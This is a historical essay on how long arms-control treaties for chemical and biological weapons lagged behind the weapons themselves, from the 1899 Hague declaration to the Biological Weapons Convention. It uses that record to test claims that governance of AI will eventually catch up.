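# How long arms control lagged behind chemical and biological weapons, and what it implies for AI

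## The claim that governance catches up, and how to measure a lag

Chemical weapons kill or injure with toxic chemicals. Biological weapons use disease organisms or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of both in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or keep biological and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons. People who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these treaties as evidence that governments eventually bring a dangerous technology under control. How well the treaties support that claim depends on how late each ban came, what brought it about, whether outsiders could check compliance, and who broke it.

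The most confident version of the claim comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The campaign wants governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions, or "red lines", for the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The organisers argue that such an agreement is possible because, when inaction would be catastrophic, "humanity has consistently come together to establish binding rules". Their evidence is a list of treaties. The BWC appears near the top, next to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as an agreement that Cold War enemies reached despite their distrust. In a 2026 revision the organisers added the CWC, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

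António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made much the same case to the Security Council in the week of the launch. According to Mishra (2025), in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, he said that states had dealt with destabilising technologies before, citing nuclear weapons and air travel, by agreeing on rules and setting up institutions. He added that the window for doing so with AI was closing. The Red Lines organisers give a similar warning, so neither he nor they use the record to argue that states can wait.

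Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In May 2023 he was still fairly hopeful, and suggested that an agreement like the CWC might be a good first step against weaponised AI (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024 he told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that something like the Geneva Convention might come eventually, but only once we had seen "very nasty things happen first, just like with chemical weapons" (*Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*). He was talking about robot soldiers, not AI in general. He was also using "Geneva Convention" loosely, since the Geneva Conventions protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, and the gas ban is in the Geneva Protocol.

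Hinton still signed the Red Lines call, though the organisers note that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. In April 2026 he was again asking for rules in advance. *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (Okic, 2026) reports that he compared AI to a very fast car with no steering wheel, and said regulation must supply one.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

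These statements differ in strength. The strong form of the catch-up claim is that governance reliably arrives in time to prevent great harm from a dangerous technology. The weak form is that governance eventually arrives and reduces harm, though often after a disaster and with violations. The word "consistently" suggests the strong form. Hinton's remark is close to the weak form, but he gives no assurance that the rules will work.

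The Red Lines organisers also make a more modest claim than either, that cooperation is possible. A single treaty is enough to prove this, and the BWC does. But we can't infer from two hostile blocs signing one treaty that the next will come in time, or that anyone will comply with it.

A few cases would refute the strong form of the claim, that governance reliably arrives in time, if a weapon caused mass casualties before any ban bound the states that used it, or in spite of a ban. Good evidence for the claim is harder to find than it looks. An army may leave a weapon unused because its generals think it useless or fear retaliation in kind, and then the treaty deserves little of the credit.

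The weak form can fail if states argue over a ban for decades without agreeing on one, or if they sign one and continue their programmes at the same scale. But nobody can refute the claim that governance "eventually" catches up unless it has a time limit, because rules for any unregulated technology might still be on the way. Measuring the lag helps make "eventually" more specific. The weak form also assumes that a disaster leaves people able to learn from it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, doubts this for AI, with which "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

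Chemical and biological weapons are favourable cases for both the strong and weak forms of the claim. Every entry on the Red Lines list is a case in which states reached an agreement, and showing that they do so "consistently" would also require counting the attempts that failed. If the strong form fails even on examples its own supporters picked, that counts heavily against it. The weak form's success on the same examples would offer some reassurance about these two kinds of weapon, but much less about technologies that never got a treaty.

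### Why rules tend to come late

The best-known explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his original statement in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people could control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The cost comes from entrenchment, because firms, jobs, habits and other technologies have grown up around the technology, and the people who depend on it resist change.

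Collingridge did not consider control hopeless, and his remedies include keeping several technical options open, limiting entrenchment, and preferring decisions that people can correct once they discover a mistake. On this view, a late rule does less damage if people have kept the technology reversible in the meantime. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

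The dilemma only partly fits weapons. Gas shells are made to harm people, so governments can hardly claim not to know about the harm, though they may misjudge its scale. Entrenchment applies fairly well, since arsenals come with factories, budgets and military branches that want to keep them. But the dilemma leaves out rivalry. A government that knows what a weapon does, and has little invested in it, may still refuse a ban because it does not trust its enemy to obey it.

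*Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson's law review article on environmental and safety risks, makes the most careful catch-up claim, which concerns pollution. Parson accepts that the dilemma is real but argues that history refutes its starkest reading, on which adequate control is impossible. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. "But control does catch up", Parson writes. He explains that car exhaust is a known flow of known substances, so regulators understand how it does harm even when the engine is new. Advocates of control often lose the first round or two, but their case becomes easier to win as the pollution grows and the remedies get cheaper.

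Parson adds a condition that the political versions of the claim leave out: the pattern counts as success only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage while the rules are being developed. He also lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled badly, including technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. That description fits AI better than it fits nerve gas.

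Lawyers have a related idea, the "pacing problem", which is the subject of the essays in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Marchant argues that fields such as computing and DNA sequencing improve exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over recent decades. One of his examples is an American clean-air statute in which Congress tied attainment requirements to a particular ozone standard, but also obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. Once the agency updates it, enforcing the requirements as written becomes absurd. International bodies may be slower still. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, a commentary on the Security Council debate at which Guterres spoke, describes the UN using procedures from the era of telegrams to deal with technologies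 that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form".

If Collingridge is right, efforts to ban a weapon will usually begin only after it has done visible harm, and its owners will then resist them, however fast diplomats work. If the pacing problem is the main obstacle, a treaty may already be out of date when it takes effect.

Some writers doubt that the gap is a problem. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, objects that the worry rests partly on technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society as an outside force. Rinehart (2025) applies the point to AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, arguing that when the gap widens, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. Dickinson (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *Law Proofing the Future* that the historical pattern is panic followed by bad legislation,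 that hasty statutes protect incumbent firms, and that long-standing general law on fraud, contracts and injury can already deal with most new technology.

These are serious arguments about domestic law, but they lose much of their force between states. Courts don't apply negligence law to a foreign government's nerve gas, so states have little general law to rely on while they wait. Waiting also makes sense only where people can repair the mistakes made in the meantime, which is Parson's condition again. Dickinson's preference for broad, abstract rules over narrow ones that quickly become outdated does still apply. The definitions in the BWC and the CWC show that their drafters came to a similar view.

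### Which clock to read

A lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated stage of control. The stage must be specified because a treaty takes effect in stages. Negotiators first agree on a text. States then sign it, which signals that they intend to join but does not yet bind them to its terms. They agree to be bound by ratifying it, usually after a vote in their parliaments. The treaty enters into force, and begins to bind those states, only after enough states have ratified it. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997.

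Signature and entry-into-force dates are easy to mix up. The Red Lines list gives the year of entry into force for the BWC, the CWC and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the year of signature for the Mine Ban Treaty (1997) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), neither of which bound anyone until two years later. This makes the list unsuitable for calculating an average lag, though the inconsistency doesn't suggest any intent to mislead.

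In measuring a lag, the kind of rule matters more than its date. A use ban, such as the Geneva Protocol, forbids states to use a weapon in war but lets them make and keep it. A possession ban, such as the BWC or the CWC, also forbids developing, making and keeping the weapon. Ending the measurement at a use ban therefore gives a shorter lag, but the arsenals are still in place at that point.

Many of the materials and much of the equipment used to make chemical and biological weapons also serve medicine, farming or industry. This dual use complicates bans on possession, because possession alone does not show intent. Both conventions therefore apply a general purpose criterion, which bans materials according to what their owner intends them for. The criterion has the great advantage of covering agents that nobody has invented yet, but outsiders must judge the owner's purpose, which is much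 harder to see than a tank or a missile silo.

A third possible stopping point is therefore verification, which means outside checks on whether a state keeps the treaty, such as declarations and inspections. The CWC has such a system, with inspections carried out by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the BWC does not. It is hard to put a date on verification, because inspectors can start work years before their system is good enough to catch a determined cheat. The last possible stopping point is the destruction of stocks. Inspectors can confirm the destruction only of stocks that a state has declared or that they have found, so this endpoint is less firm than it looks.

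The start of the clock is just as open to choice:

- **First feasibility**, when some state could have made the weapon. This is the right start for asking how long the danger existed without a rule, but it is hard to date, since knowledge grows by degrees and weapons programmes are secret.
- **First mass use.** This date is usually the clearest, and it marks the harm that the strong form promises to prevent. It also treats every earlier warning as if nobody had given it, and for a weapon that no one has used on a large scale the clock never starts.
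- **First proposal for a ban.** Starting here measures how fast diplomacy works once it begins. It flatters governments that ignore a danger for decades and then move quickly.

Because a lag can be measured between many different starts and ends, an optimist and a pessimist can each find one in the same history that supports their view. Poison gas is the clearest example. In 1899, before any army had used gas on a large scale, governments agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. The lag from the first mass use to the first ban on use is therefore negative, and by that measure alone the strong form of the claim would seem to have passed its first test.

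## 1899 to 1945: a gas ban that failed and a use ban that partly held

The Hague declaration of 1899 came before the weapon it restricted, and it had a distant precedent in the Strasbourg Agreement of 1675, in which France and the Holy Roman Empire promised each other not to use poisoned bullets. But the governments of 1899 gave up very little. The text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. It did not cover gas delivered by other means or, arguably, shells that scattered metal as well as gas. States could still make and store gas shells. The declaration bound its parties only in wars with each other, and it stopped applying once a non-party joined either side.

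The declaration entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*). Britain joined only on 30 August 1907, according to diplomatic notes in the British Foreign Office's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907).

Delegates found this promise easy to make. Russia had called the conference to slow the arms race, but most of its proposals failed when they covered weapons that armies already had or expected to get soon. *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, a contemporary account by the American delegate Frederick Holls, reports that the delegates rejected a limit on new high explosives by twelve votes to nine. No great power except Russia would accept limits on improvements that made its army more effective. The delegates also put off a Russian proposal to forbid all new means of destruction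 based on electricity or chemistry. The ban on gas shells passed because no army had any. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted it largely because they didn't think it mattered.

The 1899 gas ban came at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is easy to control but its effects are hard to predict. Nobody had yet built factories, budgets or regiments around gas, so nobody fought to keep it. But the delegates had to guess what the weapon would look like, and they guessed wrong.

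Only the United States voted against the ban, and Britain made its vote conditional on unanimity. Holls reprints the three reasons given by the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the best-known naval strategist of the time. First, Mahan argued that no such shell was yet in practical use, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether it would decide battles, or whether it would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. Second, he said people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous, but armies and navies now used both without scruple. Third, he thought it illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when everyone accepted that a navy could sink an ironclad at midnight and leave four or five hundred men to drown.

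Mahan's first reason is much like Rinehart's case for waiting on AI bills, and it was half right, since the delegates did not know what they were banning. But Mahan wanted to delay the vote until somebody had produced the shell, and by then at least one army would have had a reason to keep it. The conference took a middle course on another new technology. At the suggestion of another American delegate, it banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, so that governments could reconsider the ban once inventors had made progress.

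### How the ban failed

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released chlorine from cylinders against the French lines. France had used tear gas in 1914, but this was the first successful gas attack on a large scale. According to *Asphyxiating Gases*, a newspaper report of his speech, the British war minister, Lord Kitchener, read the Hague declaration to the House of Lords within days of the attack and reminded members that Germany had signed it.

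Germany answered that a cylinder is not a projectile. A semi-official article in the *Cologne Gazette*, summarised in the June 1915 newspaper report *A German Defence*, argued that the Hague agreements were meant to prevent wholesale killing without a chance of escape. It said this would happen only if gas shells rained down on a defenceless enemy. It also compared drifting gas to the flooding that Germany's enemies had used against its troops in Flanders. Price and Tannenwald note that Germans also denied that gas was crueller than blowing soldiers to bits with howitzers.

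The German argument was reasonable on the rule's wording but much weaker on its purpose, which the *Gazette* itself described as preventing unnecessary cruelty. The dispute soon stopped mattering because both sides went on to fire gas in shells. Britain retaliated with chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, and some of it drifted back over British troops. Phosgene, a deadlier gas, followed before the end of the year, and Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917.

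By 1918 gas was an ordinary weapon. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a post on disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench, reports that soldiers regarded gas as one more nuisance alongside rats, rain and shelling, and that high commands let officers in the field decide whether to fire gas shells. When the ICRC appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives. The 1899 declaration had probably lapsed under its own terms by then, because the United States had entered the war in April 1917 without ever having joined the declaration.

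Nobody knows how many people gas killed. Estimates of total casualties run from about 500,000 to 1.3 million, and historians usually put the deaths at around 90,000, more than half of them Russian, though Russian records are poor. Official British figures list 180,983 soldiers gassed and 6,062 dead, or about 3 per cent. According to The Trench, documents declassified much later revealed that these counts left out whole categories of victims, and nobody at the time had statistics on long-term illness. Supporters of gas still used such numbers to present it as the humane choice. In 1935 an American magazine claimed that 24 per cent of US soldiers injured by shrapnel or bullets had died, against 2 per cent of those injured by gas.

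Even the lowest casualty estimates are enough to refute the strong form of the catch-up claim, because a rule had been in force for more than fourteen years before Ypres and did not prevent mass casualties. The lag is negative, but that tells us almost nothing, because measuring only up to the first ban ignores whether anyone complied with it.

### From Versailles to Washington

The victors of the First World War began by banning the defeated countries from possessing chemical weapons, but kept their own gas programmes. Articles 171 and 172 of the Versailles Treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to possess, make or import chemical weapons, and required it to disclose how it had made the ones it used in the war. Germany's allies had to accept similar terms.

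Extending the rule to everyone proved harder. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces the attempt through the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. When Britain raised the subject in 1920, the League's military advisers, all of them officers, replied that gas was cruel, but no crueller than other common methods if armies used it only against combatants. They thought that limits on peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani anticipated the problem of dual use. He argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

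Public fear kept gas weapons under discussion, and Price and Tannenwald trace much of this fear to people who wanted the weapons. In Britain and the United States, chemical firms were lobbying for tariffs and the armies' gas departments were trying to survive in peacetime, so both exaggerated what new gases could do. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening claims. The publicity ended up strengthening the demand for a ban, although the claims went well beyond what gas could do at the time.

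That demand reached the naval conference that President Warren Harding held in Washington in the winter of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict research into war gases or their manufacture. It thought the only practicable limit was a ban on gas attacks against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would leave armies free to use gas on each other. The American delegation overruled the experts, including its own, by appealing to public opinion. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted an article that banned all use of gas in war, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan accepted it.

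Root presented his article as a restatement of rules already in the Hague declaration and the Versailles Treaty. Price and Tannenwald think it passed because the delegates believed they were conceding nothing new. They also think governments would probably not have agreed to any of the bans between the wars without the Hague declaration to reaffirm. If so, the 1899 declaration did some good, even though it failed to prevent the gas attacks at Ypres. The delegates did not expect much from Root's article. The Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, admitted that it would not stop states preparing for gas warfare in peacetime.

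The Washington treaty never entered into force because France refused to ratify it over its restrictions on submarine attacks on merchant ships. The US Senate had approved it without dissent, according to a treaty history from NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group). Five governments had accepted a gas ban, but they had risked it by putting it in the same treaty as the submarine rules, and they lost it when France objected to those rules.

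### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference on regulating the arms trade, where delegates from more than forty states met in May 1925. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Zanders shows that the proposal quickly ran into trouble. States without a chemical industry objected that the ban would leave them helpless against neighbours that had one. The conference's lawyers could not agree that international law forbade gas at all, since the Washington treaty was not in force. Delegates also had no good way to distinguish a war gas from an industrial chemical.

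A ban on use avoided most of these difficulties, because nobody would have to sort chemicals at a border. The military committee at first wanted to leave even a use ban to a future conference. On 5 June the Swiss delegate asked the meeting to recognise the prohibition immediately. Burton then suggested reusing Root's article from Washington, and announced that President Calvin Coolidge would call a special conference if this one could not act. Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June, about six weeks after the conference opened. It entered into force on 8 February 1928, nearly thirteen years after Ypres.

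The Protocol covers bacteriological weapons because General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland persisted. He had asked for their inclusion in the first debate on Burton's proposal, but the drafting committee left them out. On 8 June he demanded that they be restored, arguing that states could produce such weapons cheaply and in complete secrecy, and that no army could confine an epidemic to the battlefield. Burton replied that his instructions did not mention the subject but that he would accept the amendment. The scientists whom the League had consulted shortly before doubted that germs would have much military use, although they thought governments should watch the field.

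So governments banned the use of biological weapons before any army had used them on a large scale, although Petersen (2025), in *The Polish Paradox*, notes that German saboteurs had infected farm and transport animals during the First World War. He thinks Sosnkowski may have had more immediate fears. Poland had registered 673,000 cases of epidemic typhus in 1918, its military intelligence had evidence that insurgent groups planned to use germs, and its newspapers were reporting on Soviet research. Petersen calls this a reasonable hypothesis that needs more work.

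In April 1924, a year before the conference, Poland's own general staff drew up a war plan that included biological sabotage in Germany. Between April 1943 and July 1944, the Polish underground army carried out 6,410 attacks with chemical and biological weapons against the German occupiers. Sosnkowski was commander-in-chief of the Polish forces for most of that time. Petersen counts these attacks as violations of the Protocol, because nobody had attacked Poland with such weapons, but he asks whether the rule makes sense for a people facing occupation and genocide.

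The Protocol is barely a page long and contains no inspections, no penalties and no limits on making or storing the weapons. Its parties agree to be bound "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract under which a party attacked with gas by another may reply with gas. The Protocol also gives no protection to states that have not joined, or to colonies and insurgents. Many governments made this reciprocity explicit in reservations when they ratified, declaring that the Protocol bound them only towards other parties and would cease to bind them towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it.

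The reservations turned the Protocol into a pledge not to use these weapons first. A government that reserves the right to retaliate has a lawful reason to keep the weapons, so the use ban helped to justify the arsenals rather than shrink them. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, because the later possession bans allow no exceptions.

The League later worked on possession too. Its technical committees developed the general purpose criterion, and The Trench dates the first complete version to the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. The conference failed. The legal idea behind both modern possession bans therefore existed almost forty years before governments first used it in a ban.

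The United States made the proposal that led to the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups lobbied against it. Senator David Reed complained that in a war with "the next savage race", the Protocol would force American troops to use bayonets and shrapnel instead of gas that blinded people for an hour or so. A few years earlier, the Senate had unanimously approved nearly the same words on gas. By 1925 a gas lobby had had time to organise, which is the entrenchment Collingridge would predict.

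### Ethiopia and China

Italy ratified the Protocol without reservations in April 1928. Ethiopia joined on 7 October 1935, four days after Italian troops invaded it. Both states were therefore parties when Italy began using mustard gas against Ethiopian soldiers and civilians that winter, and Italy could not claim a gap in the wording, as Germany had in 1915. It argued instead that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Price and Tannenwald observe that the Italians, unlike the Germans at Ypres, did not defend gas as humane, and take this as a sign that the norm was growing stronger. They may be right about the rhetoric, but the norm did not stop Italy from using gas.

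No government punished Italy for using gas. The League had already named Italy as the aggressor and imposed economic sanctions because of the invasion. The sanctions left out oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

Japan used gas repeatedly in its war against China from 1937 to 1945. It had signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so unlike China, it was not a party during the war. The League's Council responded in May 1938 with a resolution recalling that international law condemned the use of gas and asking governments for any information they had.

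Japan also ran the largest biological weapons programme of the period. The Japanese army's Unit 731, based near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments, and from 1940 Japanese forces attacked Chinese towns with disease. Estimates of the deaths from these attacks, based on incomplete records, range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Some foreigners knew something of the Japanese work. Petersen describes a 1936 conference in Warsaw at which Polish and Japanese officers and scientists exchanged information on biological weapons. After the war the United States gave the unit's leaders immunity from prosecution in return for their data. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in 1949, in the only trials devoted to the programme.

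Events followed the same order for biological weapons as for gas. States agreed on a rule, a state that had signed it used the weapon on a large scale about fifteen years later, and that state's weapon-makers faced only slight consequences.

### Why armies in Europe held back

The Protocol's record looks much better in Europe between 1939 and 1945. Governments on both sides expected gas attacks, stockpiled gas and gave masks to civilians, yet armies almost never used it on the battlefield. One exception came in 1942, when German forces gassed Soviet soldiers and civilians hiding in quarry tunnels in Crimea. The restraint applied only to combat. Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its extermination camps, and the Protocol did not cover these killings because it governed warfare between states.

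Historians still disagree about how much credit the ban deserves, and many attribute the restraint to fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, says the Western allies were always going to treat enemy use of gas as the trigger for using it themselves. Italy and Japan had used gas against Ethiopians and Chinese, who could not retaliate on a comparable scale, but the Axis powers knew that Britain and the United States could.

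In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happened)* concludes that deterrence, not morality, kept the weapons in storage. It quotes Churchill telling his chief military assistant that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". A later episode gives slight support to the view that morality also mattered. In July 1944 Churchill's military chiefs advised against starting gas warfare, and he gave way, grumbling that he could not fight the clergy and the generals at the same time.

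Deterrence does not easily explain why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that the United States faced no threat of retaliation there. They may overstate the second point, since Japan did have gas, but it could not have matched American supplies. The United States was not a party to the Protocol, yet President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 that it would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. In the caves, American troops used flame-throwers instead of gas, burning Japanese soldiers alive.

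Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, since the threat of incendiaries did not stop either side from burning cities. They attribute the difference to a moral taboo. Decades of bans and denunciations had set gas apart from other weapons, so a state would have to decide deliberately to break the taboo. This made it possible to deter gas attacks, although nobody managed to deter the bombing of cities.

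Dorsey disputes part of this in *Holding Their Breath*. Her archival research suggests that neither experts nor the public in the Allied countries regarded chemical warfare as obsolete or taboo, and that both spent a great deal of time preparing for it. But a no-first-use pledge permits preparing to retaliate, so the preparations don't show that the pledge had no effect. Dorsey herself concludes that arms control worked, though for various reasons.

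The armies were also less ready to use gas than their stocks suggest. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas. But many of the newest agents were not in usable form when the war began. Early victories with conventional weapons then made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials grew scarce. Price and Tannenwald accept that unpreparedness mattered, but they attribute it to legal and moral opposition to gas, which kept armies from adopting it as a standard weapon between the wars. That is plausible for peacetime budgets and training, but it does not explain the wartime shortage of raw materials.

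*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares three methods of warfare that governments singled out as inhumane between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. When the war began, the governments wanted to observe limits on all three, even though they considered them militarily significant. The limits on submarine attacks broke down soon after the fighting started, and those on bombing followed, but the limit on gas held.

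Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Accidents and stray attacks happened with all three methods. When a weapon suited a service's preferred way of fighting, its officers treated an incident as a provocation and pointed out the advantages of escalating. When it did not, they accepted the incident as an accident, played down inflammatory information, and tried to reassure the enemy. Gas fell into the second group in both Britain and Germany.

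The comparison with submarine warfare and bombing weakens the case that law or morality deserves most of the credit, because both had been condemned too. It weakens the case for simple deterrence almost as much, since Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate. On balance, fear of retaliation best explains who was gassed, and the taboo best explains American restraint in the Pacific. Legro's theory explains why restraint on gas survived accidents. The Protocol contributed to all of this by drawing a clear line at gas and keeping it out of ordinary training and doctrine, but it probably would not have held on its own. It failed in Ethiopia and China, where the victims could not retaliate and the attackers' armies were willing to use gas.

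### A new class of weapon, in secret

Deterrence works best when each side knows roughly what the other has, and in the Second World War neither side did. In 1936 a chemist looking for insecticides at the German company IG Farben discovered tabun, the first of the nerve agents, which are far more toxic than anything armies had used in the First World War. The company's researchers found a second, sarin, about two years later. A plant at Dyhernfurth in Silesia began producing tabun for the German military in 1942 and had made about 12,000 tonnes by the end of the war.

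Allied intelligence missed all of this, and British scientists identified tabun only in April 1945, when they examined captured German shells. In 1943, Hitler's advisers wrongly told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. That mistake, which had nothing to do with any treaty, may have helped keep the weapon out of the war.

The Protocol covers poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it already applied to nerve agents, which nobody had discovered when it was signed. Germany would have broken it by using them first. But the Protocol did not forbid inventing, producing or hiding them, and nobody had the right to inspect. After 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took over the German research and started their own nerve-agent programmes, which the Protocol did not forbid either.

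## 1946 to 1975: how biological weapons were banned without inspections

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also worked on biological weapons after the war. The American army did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and kept a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, describes tests in which the army exposed volunteer soldiers to disease and released stand-ins for germ agents in American cities. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the later 1950s and kept only defensive research at Porton Down. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and Western governments knew very little about it.

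In 1948 a UN commission included lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with atomic ones, in its definition of weapons of mass destruction. For the next twenty years diplomats mostly treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject and made no progress on either. Governments eventually banned biological weapons first, even though gas had killed far more soldiers, because armies cared much less about keeping biological weapons.

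### Public anger over chemicals

American forces in Vietnam had sprayed herbicides since 1962 and used tear gas since 1965. The US government had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and it maintained that the Protocol covered neither. But in December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered both.

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after the army tested a nerve agent at the nearby Dugway Proving Ground. According to *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007), Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, watched a television programme about chemical weapons in February 1969 and realised how little Congress knew about the American ones. He began asking questions in public. In May the army had to postpone a plan to move 27,000 tons of poison gas to the East Coast and dump it at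 sea.

Nearly all of this anger was about chemicals, yet the weapons that the United States gave up that November were biological.

### Britain separates germs from gas

Britain had proposed negotiating on chemical and biological weapons separately at the Geneva disarmament conference in the summer of 1968. Its diplomats argued that armies had used gas on a large scale, and that states which thought they might still need it would not give it up without inspections. Few states relied on biological weapons, they said, so a ban on those could go ahead.

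The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected that the Geneva Protocol had covered both chemical and biological weapons since 1925, and that a new treaty on only one of them might suggest that the other was acceptable, or at least less urgent to ban. They had a point, since the chemical ban took more than twenty years longer. Guthrie records that the American ambassador, James Leonard, told the conference on 3 July 1969 that his government was not sure it wanted a separate treaty either.

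A week later the British minister Fred Mulley presented a full draft. Its parties would promise never to use, make or acquire biological weapons, or do research aimed at making them. They would destroy their stocks within three months. A state that thought someone had used biological weapons against it could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate and report to the Security Council. Britain attached a draft Security Council resolution that would give the Secretary-General standing authority to investigate, so that a permanent member could not veto each investigation.

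### Nixon's decision

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, asked for a review of the American programmes. According to Wampler, he expected criticism of them to grow. The same day Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. Meselson had been a colleague of Henry Kissinger, now President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and sent him papers arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use to the United States. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson argued that a country with such a leading military role could do much to encourage or restrain this kind of warfare elsewhere.

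Kissinger ordered the review in May. The National Security Council staff summarised its results in a top-secret paper, now public, for a meeting on 30 October. They described biological weapons as cheap, unreliable and hard to control. Disease spreads too slowly for quick retaliation, and in an all-out war with the Soviet Union it would probably add nothing to what nuclear weapons had already done. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only disable people might help, but only against an unprepared enemy who could not hit back.

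The staff offered four options for the programme:

- keep a full capability;
- keep only the disabling agents;
- keep research for both attack and defence;
- keep research for defence alone.

Laird's department recommended the last option, as did every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Somebody added that exception to the page by hand. The staff noted that only this option would allow the United States to support Britain's draft.

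Other advisers pushed in the same direction. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told Kissinger that a panel of scientists wanted to end all offensive work and destroy the stocks. He urged Nixon to publicise such a decision widely, because the government's earlier inconsistency had left so much "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Charles Yost, the ambassador to the UN, warned that his delegation would have difficulty if the government still had no position. By the time the full council met on 18 November, the question of biological weapons was hardly controversial. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the State Department's guide to the declassified papers, notes that the meeting concentrated on chemical weapons.

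Nixon announced the result on 25 November 1969, telling reporters that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) committed the United States to renounce every form of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks, limit its research to defence, and associate itself with the principles of the British draft. The memorandum still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it, and another government would have had trouble telling such research from a weapons programme.

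Nixon treated gas differently in the same memorandum. He promised not to use lethal or disabling chemicals first, exempted tear gas and herbicides from that promise, and kept the arsenal, then about 30,000 tons of agent, for retaliation. The staff had reasoned that it would make an enemy who used gas fight in masks and protective clothing too, but they could find no such purpose for germs.

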